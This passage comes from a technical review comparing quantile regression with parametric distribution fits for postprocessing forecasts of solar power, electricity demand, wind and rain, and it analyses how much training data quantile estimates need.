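The DRN and the quantile regression network make a fairer comparison because both received the same 51 forecasts, pooled all times of day and passed their inputs through hidden layers. Tuning was still an important difference. Mayer and colleagues ran 100 trials per plant to find good settings for each quantile network, allowing up to 200 neurons in a layer. The DRN had the same three layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons at every plant, although it benefited from averaging ten training runs.

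Tuning could explain part of the gap in skill between 12.9% and 14.7%. It is unlikely to explain the gap in reliability, because linear quantile regression has no hidden layers to tune and was almost as well calibrated as the best quantile network. All four quantile methods were more reliable than all three parametric ones.

Replacing the normal distribution with free quantiles improved skill about as much as replacing weighted sums with a network. Free quantiles added 1.4 percentage points of skill for the methods based on weighted sums (EMOS and linear quantile regression) and 1.9 points for the networks. Using a network added 1.7 points under the normal distribution and 2.2 points with free quantiles. These figures only roughly measure the effect of each change, because the methods also differed in inputs and tuning.

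The parametric methods all used a normal distribution censored at zero and full capacity. A skewed distribution, or one whose upper limit varied with the sun's position, might have done better. The study therefore shows only that quantile networks beat the censored normal distribution on these data.

### Electricity demand

Chęć and colleagues found the opposite ranking for day-ahead electricity demand in Germany, Poland and New England. They fitted a separate model for each hour of the day on the preceding 208 weeks of data and moved this window forward daily. The test period was 1,831 days, from late December 2020 to the end of 2025.

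Some of their models used only a point forecast of demand for the target hour. Others also used recent point forecasts, recent demand, forecast temperature and the day of the week. The table gives the pinball loss averaged over 99 percentiles. The last four rows are GAMLSS models, and "varying" means the spread depends on the predictors.

| Method | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
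| Quantile regression, one predictor | 505.4 | 124.6 | 55.3 |
| Normal, constant spread, one predictor | 505.6 | 124.4 | 56.1 |
| Quantile regression, all predictors | 497.7 | 122.1 | 54.3 |
| Normal, constant spread, all predictors | 488.2 | 118.7 | 54.4 |
| Normal, varying spread, all predictors | 484.6 | 119.1 | 53.7 |
| Student's t, varying spread, all predictors | 484.7 | 119.2 | 53.4 |
| Johnson's SU, varying spread, all predictors | 485.9 | 119.4 | 53.5 |

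The best GAMLSS model's loss was 2.6% lower than that of quantile regression with the same predictors in Germany, 2.8% lower in Poland and 1.7% lower in New England. The choice of distribution family explains little of this difference. With one predictor, quantile regression and the normal distribution nearly tied in Germany and Poland, and quantile regression was 1.5% better in New England. The three distribution families also scored almost the same. If the errors are already close to normal, leaving the distribution's shape free improves the forecasts little.

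Letting the normal model's spread vary improved its forecasts in Germany and New England but made them slightly worse in Poland. In Germany, the varying spread accounted for 3.6 of the 13.1 by which the normal model beat quantile regression. In New England, it accounted for the whole advantage, since the normal model with constant spread did slightly worse than quantile regression. Quantile regression can also vary the spread, by using different weights at each level, but it did worse than the normal model with constant spread by 9.5 in Germany and 3.4 in Poland.

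One possible reason is that GAMLSS related temperature to demand with a smooth curve, while quantile regression used a straight line. Heating and air conditioning often raise demand in both cold and hot weather, and a straight line can't follow that pattern. But Chęć and colleagues did not test quantile regression with a temperature curve or GAMLSS with a straight line, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 9.5 the curve explains.

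The number of coefficients may also matter. Quantile regression had 14 coefficients at each of 99 quantile levels, or 1,386 for each hour of the day. The normal model with constant spread used one set of weights for the centre, a temperature curve and a single number for the spread. Its 99 percentiles moved up and down together, so every training case helped to estimate all of them.

The software is another possible cause. Chęć and colleagues fitted quantile regression with QuantileRegressor from the Python library scikit-learn, and do not report its penalty setting. By default, QuantileRegressor adds the sum of the absolute weights to the average pinball loss it minimises. With demand in megawatts, a Monday effect of 500 would add 500 to that total, about as much as the average loss in Germany, so the fit would shrink such effects strongly. The default penalty would hardly affect the models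 with one predictor, because the weight on a point forecast of demand is close to 1. The near tie between those models is therefore the cleanest evidence about the distribution family.

Quantile regression did relatively worse in the outer percentiles, where a free distribution shape might seem most useful. Over the lowest ten and highest ten percentiles, the normal model with varying spread beat it by 3.3% in Germany, 4.2% in Poland and 2.2% in New England, compared with 2.6%, 2.5% and 1.2% over all 99 percentiles. Although Student's t and Johnson's SU can adapt the weight of their tails, they scored within 0.3% of the normal distribution on these outer percentiles.

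A better point forecast has a much larger effect than any of these differences. Grid operators publish demand forecasts that are systematically biased. Chęć and colleagues replaced them with forecasts from a regression that selects from 175 candidate predictors, and the table uses these replacements. For quantile regression with one predictor, the change lowered the loss by 30% in Germany, from 721.7 to 505.4, and by 36% in New England. The normal model with one predictor improved by about the same amounts.

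Chęć and colleagues also tested NGBoost, which fits a normal distribution but predicts its mean and standard deviation more flexibly, using a long series of decision trees. Even with the full set of predictors, its loss was higher than quantile regression's in all three markets (506.4 in Germany, 126.6 in Poland and 58.0 in New England). They used the software's default settings, so tuning might have improved the results. Demand is also almost a linear function of a good point forecast, and trees can only approximate a line with steps.

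### Wind gusts

An earlier, larger comparison makes it easier to separate the effect of the distribution family from that of the predictors. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) applied eight methods to a 20-member ensemble from the German weather service. They trained on data from December 2010 through 2015 and tested on 2016, at 175 stations and lead times of up to 21 hours.

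Three of the methods used only the ensemble's gust forecasts, while the other five could also use forecasts of 60 other weather variables. In the table, coverage and width refer to intervals that should contain 90.5% of observations. CRPS and width are in metres per second.

| Method | Shape of the distribution | Other weather variables | Mean CRPS | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Ensemble members | No | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
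| EMOS | Truncated logistic | No | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Member-by-member | Ensemble members | No | 0.97 | 90.8% | 6.10 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | Free | No | 0.98 | 84.0% | 4.72 |
| Boosted EMOS | Truncated logistic | Yes | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
| Quantile regression forest | Free | Yes | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 |
| DRN | Truncated logistic | Yes | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 |
| Bernstein quantile network | Smooth quantile function | Yes | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.94 |
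| Histogram network | Probabilities of 20 bins | Yes | 0.86 | 90.2% | 5.07 |

Methods that used similar information had similar scores, whether or not they assumed a particular distribution family. The DRN and the Bernstein network both scored 0.84. When Schulz and Lerch tested the difference for each combination of station and lead time, the DRN was significantly better in 46.6% of cases and the Bernstein network in 43.3%. Boosted EMOS and the forest were also closely matched, performing significantly better in 32.9% and 35.2% of cases, respectively.

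The two networks were closely but not exactly matched. The Bernstein network received all 20 sorted gust forecasts, while the DRN received only their mean and standard deviation. The Bernstein network therefore had slightly more information about the shape of the ensemble, but its average score was no better.

Adding predictors improved the forecasts much more than leaving the distribution's shape unrestricted. EMOS and boosted EMOS both use a truncated logistic distribution and weighted sums of predictors, but the additional weather variables in boosted EMOS lowered the CRPS from 0.95 to 0.88 (7%). The DRN lowered it further to 0.84 with the same distribution family. Part of that improvement comes from its nonlinear relations and part from training one network on all 175 stations, whereas boosted EMOS had a separate model for each station. All the methods except isotonic distributional regression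 were well calibrated, so the better scores came mainly from narrower prediction intervals.

Isotonic distributional regression had the second-narrowest intervals, after the raw ensemble, but they contained too few observations. It makes the weakest assumptions of the methods in the table, and five years of data from one station were apparently not enough to calibrate it. Otherwise, methods that fix the shape of the distribution and methods that leave it free were generally about equally well calibrated.

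The choice of distribution family probably mattered less for wind gusts than for solar power because the truncated logistic distribution suited the data. Schulz and Lerch also tried truncated normal and generalized extreme value distributions and found only small differences. The truncated logistic's lower tail was slightly too heavy, which shows in the calibration histograms of all three methods that used it, but this affects light gusts, which rarely matter for warnings.

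The member-by-member method shifts and stretches the ensemble members without replacing them. Its CRPS was slightly worse than that of EMOS, but it was the only method that preserved the relations between hours, places and weather variables. The others correct each distribution separately, so on their own they cannot give the probability that gusts stay strong for three hours in a row. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem for foundation models, which learn from large collections of time series before forecasting a new one. Some of these models generate many possible future paths, and reducing the paths to quantiles or a parametric distribution at each time step discards the dependence between steps. A badly chosen parametric family may also distort the tails, and extreme quantiles need many paths to be stable.

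### Temperature, wind and rain in France

Taillardat and colleagues had already found in 2016 that the choice of predictors mattered, when they compared quantile regression forests with EMOS at 87 French stations. One forest used only the month and statistics of the variable being forecast. Another used more than 40 predictors, including radiation, snowfall and humidity. EMOS used the high-resolution forecast, the control forecast and the ensemble mean of the variable being forecast. The table gives the mean CRPS at two airports for temperature 36 hours ahead and wind speed 24 hours ahead.

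| Forecast | Raw ensemble | EMOS | Forest, same variable | Forest, added variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Lyon | 1.221 | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Temperature, Paris-Orly | 0.851 | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.671 |
| Wind, Lyon | 0.858 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.735 |
| Wind, Paris-Orly | 0.739 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.613 |

Without the added variables, the forest did worse than EMOS in three of the four cases, but with them it did better in all four. Over all stations, EMOS and the forest without the added variables performed very similarly for temperature. Taillardat and colleagues attribute the lead of the forest with added variables to those extra predictors.

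For wind speed, even the smaller forest was clearly better than EMOS on average, despite the result at Orly. Taillardat and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a good distribution family for wind speed. They tried four and chose a truncated normal distribution for its square root, but too many observations fell in the lowest position of the rank histogram, so it handled light winds poorly.

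For wind, however, Taillardat and colleagues trained EMOS on only the preceding year, because that gave it the best results, and trained the forests on nearly four years, including months after the forecast date. The comparison is fair in that each method had the training scheme that suited it, but the forests' lead cannot be attributed solely to the flexible shape of their distributions.

A forest can also keep two peaks in a distribution. In one temperature forecast for Boulogne-sur-Mer, the ensemble members formed two groups. EMOS centred its normal distribution between them, where few members lay. The forests kept both peaks and gave more weight to the one near the observed temperature. In a forecast for Le Bourget, near Paris, the forest with added variables dropped a misleading second peak. These cases show how a flexible distribution shape can help, but Taillardat and colleagues note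 that single cases cannot establish which method is better.

Rain is a harder test because it has many zeros and rare extremes. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, studied six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015. They tested EMOS with three distribution families: censored shifted gamma, censored generalized extreme value and extended generalized Pareto. EMOS used only four of the 63 available predictors because selecting predictors automatically did not improve it.

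A forest's forecasts cannot exceed the largest amount in its training sample, so in the rainfall study Taillardat and colleagues also combined the two approaches. For each new forecast, they fitted an extended generalized Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and allows for a heavy tail, to the forest's distribution. They report that the hybrid forecasts were calibrated, competed well with EMOS and improved the forecasting of heavy rain.

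According to Chęć and colleagues, Browell and Fasiolo used a similar combination in 2021 to forecast net electricity demand in Great Britain, with quantile regression for the central quantiles and a generalized Pareto distribution for the extremes. Letting the Pareto parameters depend on predictors gave narrower intervals than keeping them fixed, with no loss of calibration.

### How much the family matters

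The effect of the distribution family is easiest to see by comparing pairs of methods with similar predictors. The table shows how CRPS or pinball loss changes when a free shape or flexible quantile function replaces a fixed family, so a negative figure favours quantile regression.

| Quantity | Fixed family | Free or flexible shape | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | DRN | Quantile regression network | −2.2% |
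| Demand, Germany | Normal, one predictor | Quantile regression | 0.0% |
| Demand, Poland | Normal, one predictor | Quantile regression | +0.1% |
| Demand, New England | Normal, one predictor | Quantile regression | −1.5% |
| Wind gusts | Boosted EMOS | Quantile regression forest | about −1% |
| Wind gusts | DRN | Bernstein quantile network | about 0% |
| Temperature, Lyon | EMOS | Forest, same variable | +3.0% |
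| Temperature, Paris-Orly | EMOS | Forest, same variable | +1.3% |
| Wind, Lyon | EMOS | Forest, same variable | −0.8% |
| Wind, Paris-Orly | EMOS | Forest, same variable | +4.1% |

The rows with forests isolate the effect of a free shape less well than the others, because a forest also replaces weighted sums with groups of similar cases. Still, the largest gain from a free shape in any row is 2.2%. Adding predictors without changing the method or family usually lowered the error by more than that: by 7% for wind gusts with EMOS, by 3% to 5% for demand with a normal distribution of constant spread, and by 3% to 7% for the French forests. The exception was demand with quantile regression, where they lowered the loss by only 1.5% to 2.0%. A forecaster with plenty of data should therefore usually look for better predictors before considering a different distribution family.

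How much extra predictors help depends on what the existing forecast already contains. None of the methods in the Hungarian study used weather variables directly, but the physical model had already combined radiation, temperature and wind speed into its power forecasts. Mayer and colleagues cite a 2025 study of solar power by Horat and colleagues in which adding weather variables improved the forecasts only slightly. When extra predictors add so little, the shape of the distribution is one of the few things left to improve.

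Making the relation more flexible had less consistent effects. Networks lowered the CRPS for solar power by 2.0% to 2.5% relative to weighted sums, but NGBoost's boosted trees raised the loss for German demand by 4.5% relative to the best GAMLSS model. Flexibility helps when the relation is curved or the predictors interact. If a good point forecast already captures most of the relation, a flexible method has more to estimate and can improve the forecast only slightly.

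In the cleaner comparisons, solar power forecasts improved the most when the shape of the distribution was left free, and they also had the clearest mismatch with their assumed family. Solar output has an upper limit that changes with the sun's position, and its forecast distribution can be strongly skewed on one day and nearly symmetric on another. The demand forecasts had no comparable limit, and even families with adjustable skewness and tails barely improved on the normal distribution. These results suggest checking the calibration of a parametric fit separately for different conditions, such as clear and cloudy mornings, because poor calibration in one of them would indicate that a free shape could help.

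Most of the methods in these studies had at least four years of training data. Mayer and colleagues found that even EMOS, which has only five coefficients, forecast less well when they shortened its training period to one, two or three years. They expect constraints on the distribution to be more useful with less data, but say it is an open question how small the training sample must be before parametric methods overtake quantile regression.

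## Why does quantile regression need more data than a parametric fit?

A parametric fit can put a quantile in the wrong place if the assumed distribution family is wrong, and a longer record of past forecasts does not remove this error. Quantile regression avoids this error because it assumes no family, but its estimates depend more on which days happen to be in the record. In a short record, this extra variation can cause larger errors than a slightly wrong family would.

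### The variance of an estimated quantile

Suppose there are no predictors, and a forecaster wants the quantile at level $\tau$ of $n$ independent past errors. Minimising the pinball loss gives the empirical quantile, the value with a share $\tau$ of the errors below it. The share of errors that falls below the true quantile varies by chance, with variance $\tau(1-\tau)/n$, as for any proportion. Near the quantile, the CDF rises by the density $f$ for each unit on the error scale, so an error of $\delta$ in the share moves the estimate by about $\delta/f$. In a large sample, the variance of the estimated quantile is therefore about

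$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n f^2}.$$

The estimate is poor where $f$ is small, because the share of errors below a value then barely changes across a wide range of values. The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-537* uses an approximation with the same denominator for the uncertainty of river flow frequencies.

If the errors are normal and the forecaster assumes so, the estimate is the sample mean plus $z$ sample standard deviations, where $z=\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* points out that the sample mean and variance are sufficient statistics here, which means that the rest of the sample adds no information about a normal distribution. The mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$, the standard deviation has variance of about $\sigma^2/(2n)$, and the two are independent, so the quantile has variance

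$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{2}\right).$$

*Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* gives a 90% confidence interval of $\pm 2.81\,s/\sqrt{n}$ around the 97.5th percentile, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation. This matches the variance above, which gives a standard error of $1.71\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ at $z=1.96$. Multiplying 1.71 by 1.645 for a 90% interval gives 2.81. *Optimal Estimation under a Semiparametric Density Ratio Model* (2023) uses the same kind of argument for other exponential families, converting small errors in the parameters into an error in the quantile.

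The table compares the two estimates for truly normal data with $\sigma=1$. Relative efficiency is the variance of the fitted normal's quantile divided by that of the empirical quantile.

| Level | Density at the quantile | $n$ × variance, empirical quantile | $n$ × variance, fitted normal | Relative efficiency | Cases needed to match a normal fit to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 64% | 157 |
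| 90% | 0.175 | 2.92 | 1.82 | 62% | 160 |
| 95% | 0.103 | 4.47 | 2.35 | 53% | 190 |
| 99% | 0.027 | 13.94 | 3.71 | 27% | 376 |

The figure for the median, $2/\pi$ or 63.7%, is a classical result that *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) also gives. The extra data needed when no distribution shape is assumed hardly changes up to the 90% level, then increases steeply. If temperature errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, 100 cases give a standard error of 0.25 °C for the empirical median and 0.20 °C for the median of a fitted normal distribution. At the 99th percentile, they are 0.75 °C and 0.39 °C.

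Quantile regression needs the most data in the tails because so few observations lie there. Between the median and the 99th percentile, $\tau(1-\tau)$ falls by a factor of 25, but $f^2$ falls by a factor of 224. The empirical quantile depends on the exact position of only the few observations near it. The normal fit estimates the spread from every observation and multiplies it by 2.33 to reach the 99th percentile. Because it assumes a shape for the distribution, it can use observations in the centre to make its tail estimate more precise.

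Smoothing can recover some of the loss. In examples from *Robust Interpolated Quantile Estimators* (2026), an estimator with quadratic interpolation had a large-sample variance about 30% to 36% below that of the plain empirical quantile. Too much interpolation raised the variance again.

### Counting the coefficients

Predictors widen the gap. Suppose the outcome follows a linear equation with $p$ coefficients, including the intercept, and its errors are normal with constant spread. Averaged over the training cases, the variances of the fitted quantile are about

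$$\frac{p\,\tau(1-\tau)}{n f^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(p+\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

for quantile regression and the normal model. The normal model estimates its $p$ coefficients once, by least squares, and needs only one more number for the spread. Quantile regression estimates all $p$ afresh at each level, with the low precision of that level. At the 95% level, its relative efficiency drops from 53% with one coefficient to 38% with two and 25% with 14, the number in the electricity demand models of Chęć and colleagues. A parametric model whose spread also depends on predictors, as in EMOS, gives back some of this advantage.

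Mayer and colleagues' linear quantile regression for Hungarian solar power had an intercept and 51 weights at each of 51 quantile levels. That makes 2,652 coefficients, against five for their EMOS model. The total somewhat overstates the need for data, because each level is a separate regression that fits only 52 coefficients to the full training sample. Each solar plant had at least 68,000 readings, or about 1,300 for each of those 52 coefficients.

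The same equation would badly overfit 60 days of forecasts for one site and one time of day. A fitted quantile plane generally passes exactly through as many observations as it has coefficients. With 60 cases and 52 coefficients, only eight observations would lie off the plane, and the fit would mostly reproduce chance variation in the training data. EMOS with five coefficients would still have 12 cases per coefficient.

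If the equation in a linear quantile regression is right, its expected excess loss (the part of the loss due to estimation error) halves when the sample doubles, as it does for a correct parametric fit. Methods that also drop the equation, such as forests, generally learn more slowly. In *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022) assumed only that similar predictor values lead to similar distributions. They proved that the best guaranteed rate for the excess CRPS is then $n^{-2h/(2h+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of predictors and $h$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the distribution changes with them. Even with $h=1$, halving the excess takes 2.8 times as many cases with one predictor, eight times as many with four and 64 times as many with ten. These are worst cases over a broad class of distributions, so fewer cases may be enough on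 real data.

### One observation beyond the 98th percentile

The variance formula for the empirical quantile is a large-sample result, and it is unreliable when very few observations lie beyond the quantile. In a sample of 60 cases, an average of 1.2 observations lie above the true 98th percentile. About 30% of such samples contain none, and another 36% contain exactly one. Without predictors, minimising the pinball loss gives the second-highest value in the sample as the estimate, so one or two unusual days determine it.

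Chernozhukov, in *Extremal quantile regression*, showed that conventional theory does not apply sufficiently far in the tails, and derived the behaviour of the estimates there from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and minima. A later overview by Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, gives a rule of thumb. For an upper quantile it amounts to computing

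$$\frac{n(1-\tau)}{p},$$

the expected number of observations beyond the quantile for each coefficient. The usual normal approximation to the estimation error needs a value of about 30, or 15 to 20 when the predictors are continuous. Below 1, the estimates can be very inaccurate.

A quantile regression with an intercept and one weight, fitted to 60 cases, has 0.6 expected cases beyond the 98% level per coefficient. Raising that ratio to 15 takes 600 cases at the 95% level, 1,500 at 98% and 3,000 at 99%. The solar regressions, with 52 coefficients and outermost levels near 2% and 98%, had a ratio of about 26 at those levels. If Mayer and colleagues had fitted them separately for each quarter-hour of the day, as they did with EMOS, the 1,460 training days would have given a ratio of only 0.6.

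A sample can be large enough on average but still too small to estimate one coefficient well. Suppose one predictor indicates a rare condition, such as a thunderstorm forecast, that holds in 2% of cases. Its coefficient behaves like a quantile estimated from those cases alone, which number only 60 in a sample of 3,000.

In an extreme value approximation, estimates this far out are also distributed asymmetrically around the true quantile and tend to miss it in one direction. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that in samples of 200 from the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, this approximation described the estimates well with only five observations beyond the quantile, while the normal approximation needed 60 such observations to do comparably well. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2009) gives confidence intervals based on the extreme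 value approximation.

Chernozhukov and colleagues predicted low quantiles of Citigroup's daily share return from the previous day's returns, using 1,738 days of data and seven coefficients. At the 0.5% level, that leaves fewer than nine observations beyond the quantile, or 1.2 per coefficient. The direct estimate implied that a fall of one percentage point in Citigroup's shares lowers the next day's 0.5% quantile by 2.2 points. Extrapolating from the better-estimated 5% quantile, with an assumed tail shape, gave a drop of 4.8 points. The true figure is unknown, and the extrapolation is only as good as its tail model, but a risk manager would act differently on the two estimates.

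Medical laboratories face the same difficulty when they set a reference range, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a measurement in healthy people. According to *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, an international committee recommends at least 120 people when the laboratory assumes no distribution, which leaves three beyond each limit. One researcher proposed up to 700 for highly skewed measurements.

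### Calibrated on the training sample, too narrow afterwards

A check on the training sample reveals none of these problems, because the fit forces the shares to come out right. Give each observation above the fitted quantile a value $\eta_i=\tau$ and each one below it $\eta_i=-(1-\tau)$. The $p$ observations exactly on the fitted plane get values somewhere between. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, use the fact that at the minimum of the pinball loss these values satisfy

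$$\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i=0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i x_{ij}=0\ \text{ for each predictor } j .$$

The first sum can be zero only if the share of observations below the plane is within $p/n$ of $\tau$, which is Koenker's bound. This holds even if the predictors are useless, so a regression on columns of random numbers would pass the same test. The second equation also balances the misses against each predictor, so even separate checks for winter and summer can look good if the season is among the predictors.

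On new data the balance is gone. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, analysed quantile regression with $d$ predictors when the true relation is linear, so that the equation is correct. For levels above 50% and a small ratio $d/n$, the share of new outcomes below the estimated quantile is about

$$\tau-\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n},$$

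whatever the distribution of the errors. With ten training cases per predictor, the estimated 90th percentile lies above only 86% of new outcomes. At the 95% level the figure is 90.5%, so misses nearly double. The lower quantiles err in the mirror image, and an interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain about 81%.

Coverage tends to fall below the target because the density falls towards the tail, so setting the quantile too low loses more outcomes than setting it too high by the same amount gains. An estimated plane is too high for some predictor values and too low for others. Suppose the noise is standard normal, so that the 90th percentile is 1.28, and the estimate is 0.5 too high half the time and 0.5 too low the other half. The estimate then covers 96.3% of outcomes in the first half and 78.3% in the second, or 87.3% on average. Bai and colleagues proved that errors in the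 weights have this effect for a broader class of symmetric, single-peaked noise distributions, at quantile levels above 75%. An error in the intercept can push coverage either way.

Their theory assumes normally distributed predictors, and simulations with 100 such predictors matched it very closely. Gibbs and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 300 training cases and a target of 10% misses. The miss rate was visibly above the target with 15 or 30 predictors, and more than twice the target with 90. The formula gives 22% for 90 predictors, although the ratio of predictors to training cases is then 0.3, which is not small.

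Linear quantile regression fell short by less on real data. Bai and colleagues tested it on six public datasets, and its estimated 90th percentiles covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes, because most of the datasets had far more cases than predictors. The lowest figure came from 1,599 records of crime in US communities with 100 predictors, where the formula gives 87.5%. Coverage also fell short when they cut another dataset to ten or fewer cases per predictor. Neural networks did much worse. On the crime data, a network with 512 units per layer covered 63.1% of outcomes, and one with 64 units per layer covered 76.5%.

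Checking coverage on the training data hides the shortfall, because observations that lie exactly on the plane are not counted as misses. In the simulation with 90 predictors, 91 observations lie on the plane, nearly a third of the sample. Gibbs and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, those with positive $\eta_i$ would have been misses if the forecaster had refitted the regression without each one in turn. A single regression therefore gives a realistic estimate of coverage on new data.

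Parametric fits are also affected because they treat estimated parameters as exact, but they have few parameters to estimate. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to 60 independent normal errors exceeds 94.6% of new errors on average.

### When the assumed shape is wrong

So far we have assumed that the data are normally distributed, which is the best case for the parametric fit. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* explains why assuming the wrong family of distributions is especially risky in the tails. The usual reason for expecting a normal distribution is the central limit theorem, which describes the centre of a distribution well but not its tails.

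A rough break-even follows from the two variances. Suppose the wrong family misplaces the quantile by $b$ standard deviations, and judge each method by its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. At the 95% level the methods tie when

$$b^2+\frac{2.35}{n}=\frac{4.47}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{2.11}{b^2}.$$

The parametric fit is more accurate up to about 210 cases with $b=0.1$ and up to about 53 cases with $b=0.2$. The table shows the same calculation for other levels.

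| Level | Misplaced by 0.05 | Misplaced by 0.1 | Misplaced by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 228 | 57 | 14 |
| 90% | 440 | 110 | 28 |
| 95% | 845 | 211 | 53 |
| 99% | 4,092 | 1,023 | 256 |

If a parametric family misplaces a quantile by twice as much, quantile regression needs only a quarter as much data to match its accuracy. A slightly wrong family can therefore be the better choice for years of daily data, while a badly wrong one loses its advantage within a couple of months. A wrong family usually misplaces some quantiles more than others, so the better method may differ between the centre and the tail of the same forecast.

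These numbers use variances for normal data, so they don't apply if the data come from another family. *Smoothed Quantile Estimation via Interpolation to the Mean* (2025) notes that quantile estimators can be more efficient than the mean when a distribution is skewed or has heavy tails. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the sample median has half the variance of the sample mean.

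The simple calculation can be far off, for example when the data follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts the 95th percentile 0.08 standard deviations too high and the 99th 0.28 too low. The simple formula gives break-evens of about 300 cases for the 95th percentile and 130 for the 99th, but using the large-sample variances for this t distribution changes them to about 80 and nearly 500. At the 95% level, heavy tails reduce the normal fit's accuracy because extreme values make the sample standard deviation unstable. At the 99% level, they reduce the empirical quantile's accuracy more, because observations near it are even scarcer. The table is therefore only a guide to orders of magnitude.

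In small samples from a skewed distribution, both approaches may be inadequate. Ialongo (2018), in *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles*, simulated samples of 20, 60 and 120 cases and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true percentile. With nearly normal data of small spread, only the intervals that assumed a normal distribution were adequate for both the central and the extreme percentiles (the 2.5th and 97.5th). With clearly skewed data, the intervals that assumed normality mostly failed. The distribution-free intervals did well at the median, but at the extreme percentiles, where observations are scarce, they contained the true value less than 95% of the time even with 120 cases.

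### Days that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the training cases as independent, and forecast errors often aren't. A model that runs too warm today is likely to do so tomorrow if the weather pattern persists. If the correlation between errors $k$ days apart is $r^k$, the mean of $n$ errors is about as precise as the mean of

$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With $r=0.5$, 60 days are worth 20. The factor for a quantile is somewhat different, but the direction is the same. Dependence hurts both methods, so it need not change their relative efficiency much. It does lengthen the record needed before quantile regression catches up. If three days carry the information of one, the break-even of 210 cases becomes 630 days.

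Frequent readings add less information than the same number of independent ones. The 68,000 readings at each Hungarian solar plant come from 1,460 days, and a forecast that misses fog at 8:00 will usually miss it at 8:15 too. The 26 tail observations per coefficient are therefore equivalent to fewer than 26 independent ones.

Runs of extreme errors harm estimates of the outer quantiles most. The extreme value results that Chernozhukov and colleagues review allow some dependence, but they assume that extremes do not cluster, so one market crash is unlikely to immediately follow another. Storms can easily violate this assumption. If a 60-day sample has three very large wind forecast errors, all three may come from one storm, and the estimated 98th percentile then depends on a single event.

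## What has happened when training samples were short?

In theory, parametric fits should do better on short training samples because their estimates vary less, unless the distribution family is badly wrong. Results on real data only partly support this. EMOS narrowly beat quantile regression when both were trained on 60 days of wind forecasts, but quantile regression beat normal distributions on electricity prices, with training windows as short as 28 days.

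### Sixty days of wind forecasts

Kocsis and Baran trained both methods on only the preceding 60 days, at 9,246 stations and for lead times of 1 to 15 days. For EMOS, they used a truncated normal distribution and estimated its four coefficients from a single station's 60 cases.

Quantile regression could not work this way because it required estimating three spline curves at each of 50 levels, and 60 cases leave only about 1.2 observations beyond each outermost quantile. Kocsis and Baran therefore grouped stations with similar recent wind speeds and forecast errors into 100 clusters and fitted one set of curves per cluster. An average cluster had 92 stations and about 5,500 training cases, with about 109 cases beyond each outermost quantile.

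The ranking depended on the measure and the lead time.

| Measure | Which method did better |
|---|---|
| Mean CRPS | EMOS up to day 7, but significantly only for the first three days (physics-based ensemble) or four days (AI-based ensemble) |
| Pinball loss, 5% level | Quantile regression, significantly at every lead time |
| Pinball loss, 10% level | Quantile regression in general |
| Pinball loss, 25% level | EMOS at short lead times, quantile regression at longer ones |
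| Pinball loss, 75% level | EMOS at short lead times, with no reversal later |
| Pinball loss, 90% and 95% levels | EMOS at short lead times, quantile regression at longer ones (significantly after day 7 at the 95% level) |
| Rank histogram and coverage | Quantile regression |

At short lead times, quantile regression was better calibrated but had the higher CRPS. Its forecasts therefore probably distinguished less well between situations with different outcomes, perhaps because it pooled data from several stations. If the ensemble runs 1 m/s too high at a sheltered station and 1 m/s too low at an exposed one in the same cluster, EMOS removes both biases because it is fitted to each station separately. A single equation for the cluster, with only ensemble percentiles as predictors, cannot correct the two biases separately, so it widens the forecasts to cover both. As in Hamill's example,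 the combined rank histogram can then be flat even though the forecasts are biased at each station. Clustering stations by recent errors limits this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

The results at the 5% level suggest a fault in the distribution family instead. EMOS was significantly better than the reference (the 50 most recent observations) only up to day 5, and Taillardat and colleagues' truncated normal model had also handled light winds poorly. At long lead times the ensemble contains little information, so a good forecast approaches the long-run distribution of wind speeds. That distribution usually has a long right tail, which could explain why the truncated normal fell behind at the 95% level, and more training data would not correct either fault.

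EMOS and quantile regression differed both in how they pooled the data and in what they assumed about the shape of the distribution, so the study cannot show which difference gave EMOS its lead. Kocsis and Baran themselves suggest the training schemes could explain it. Fitting EMOS to the same clusters would have helped separate the two effects. The test period was also only 79 days.

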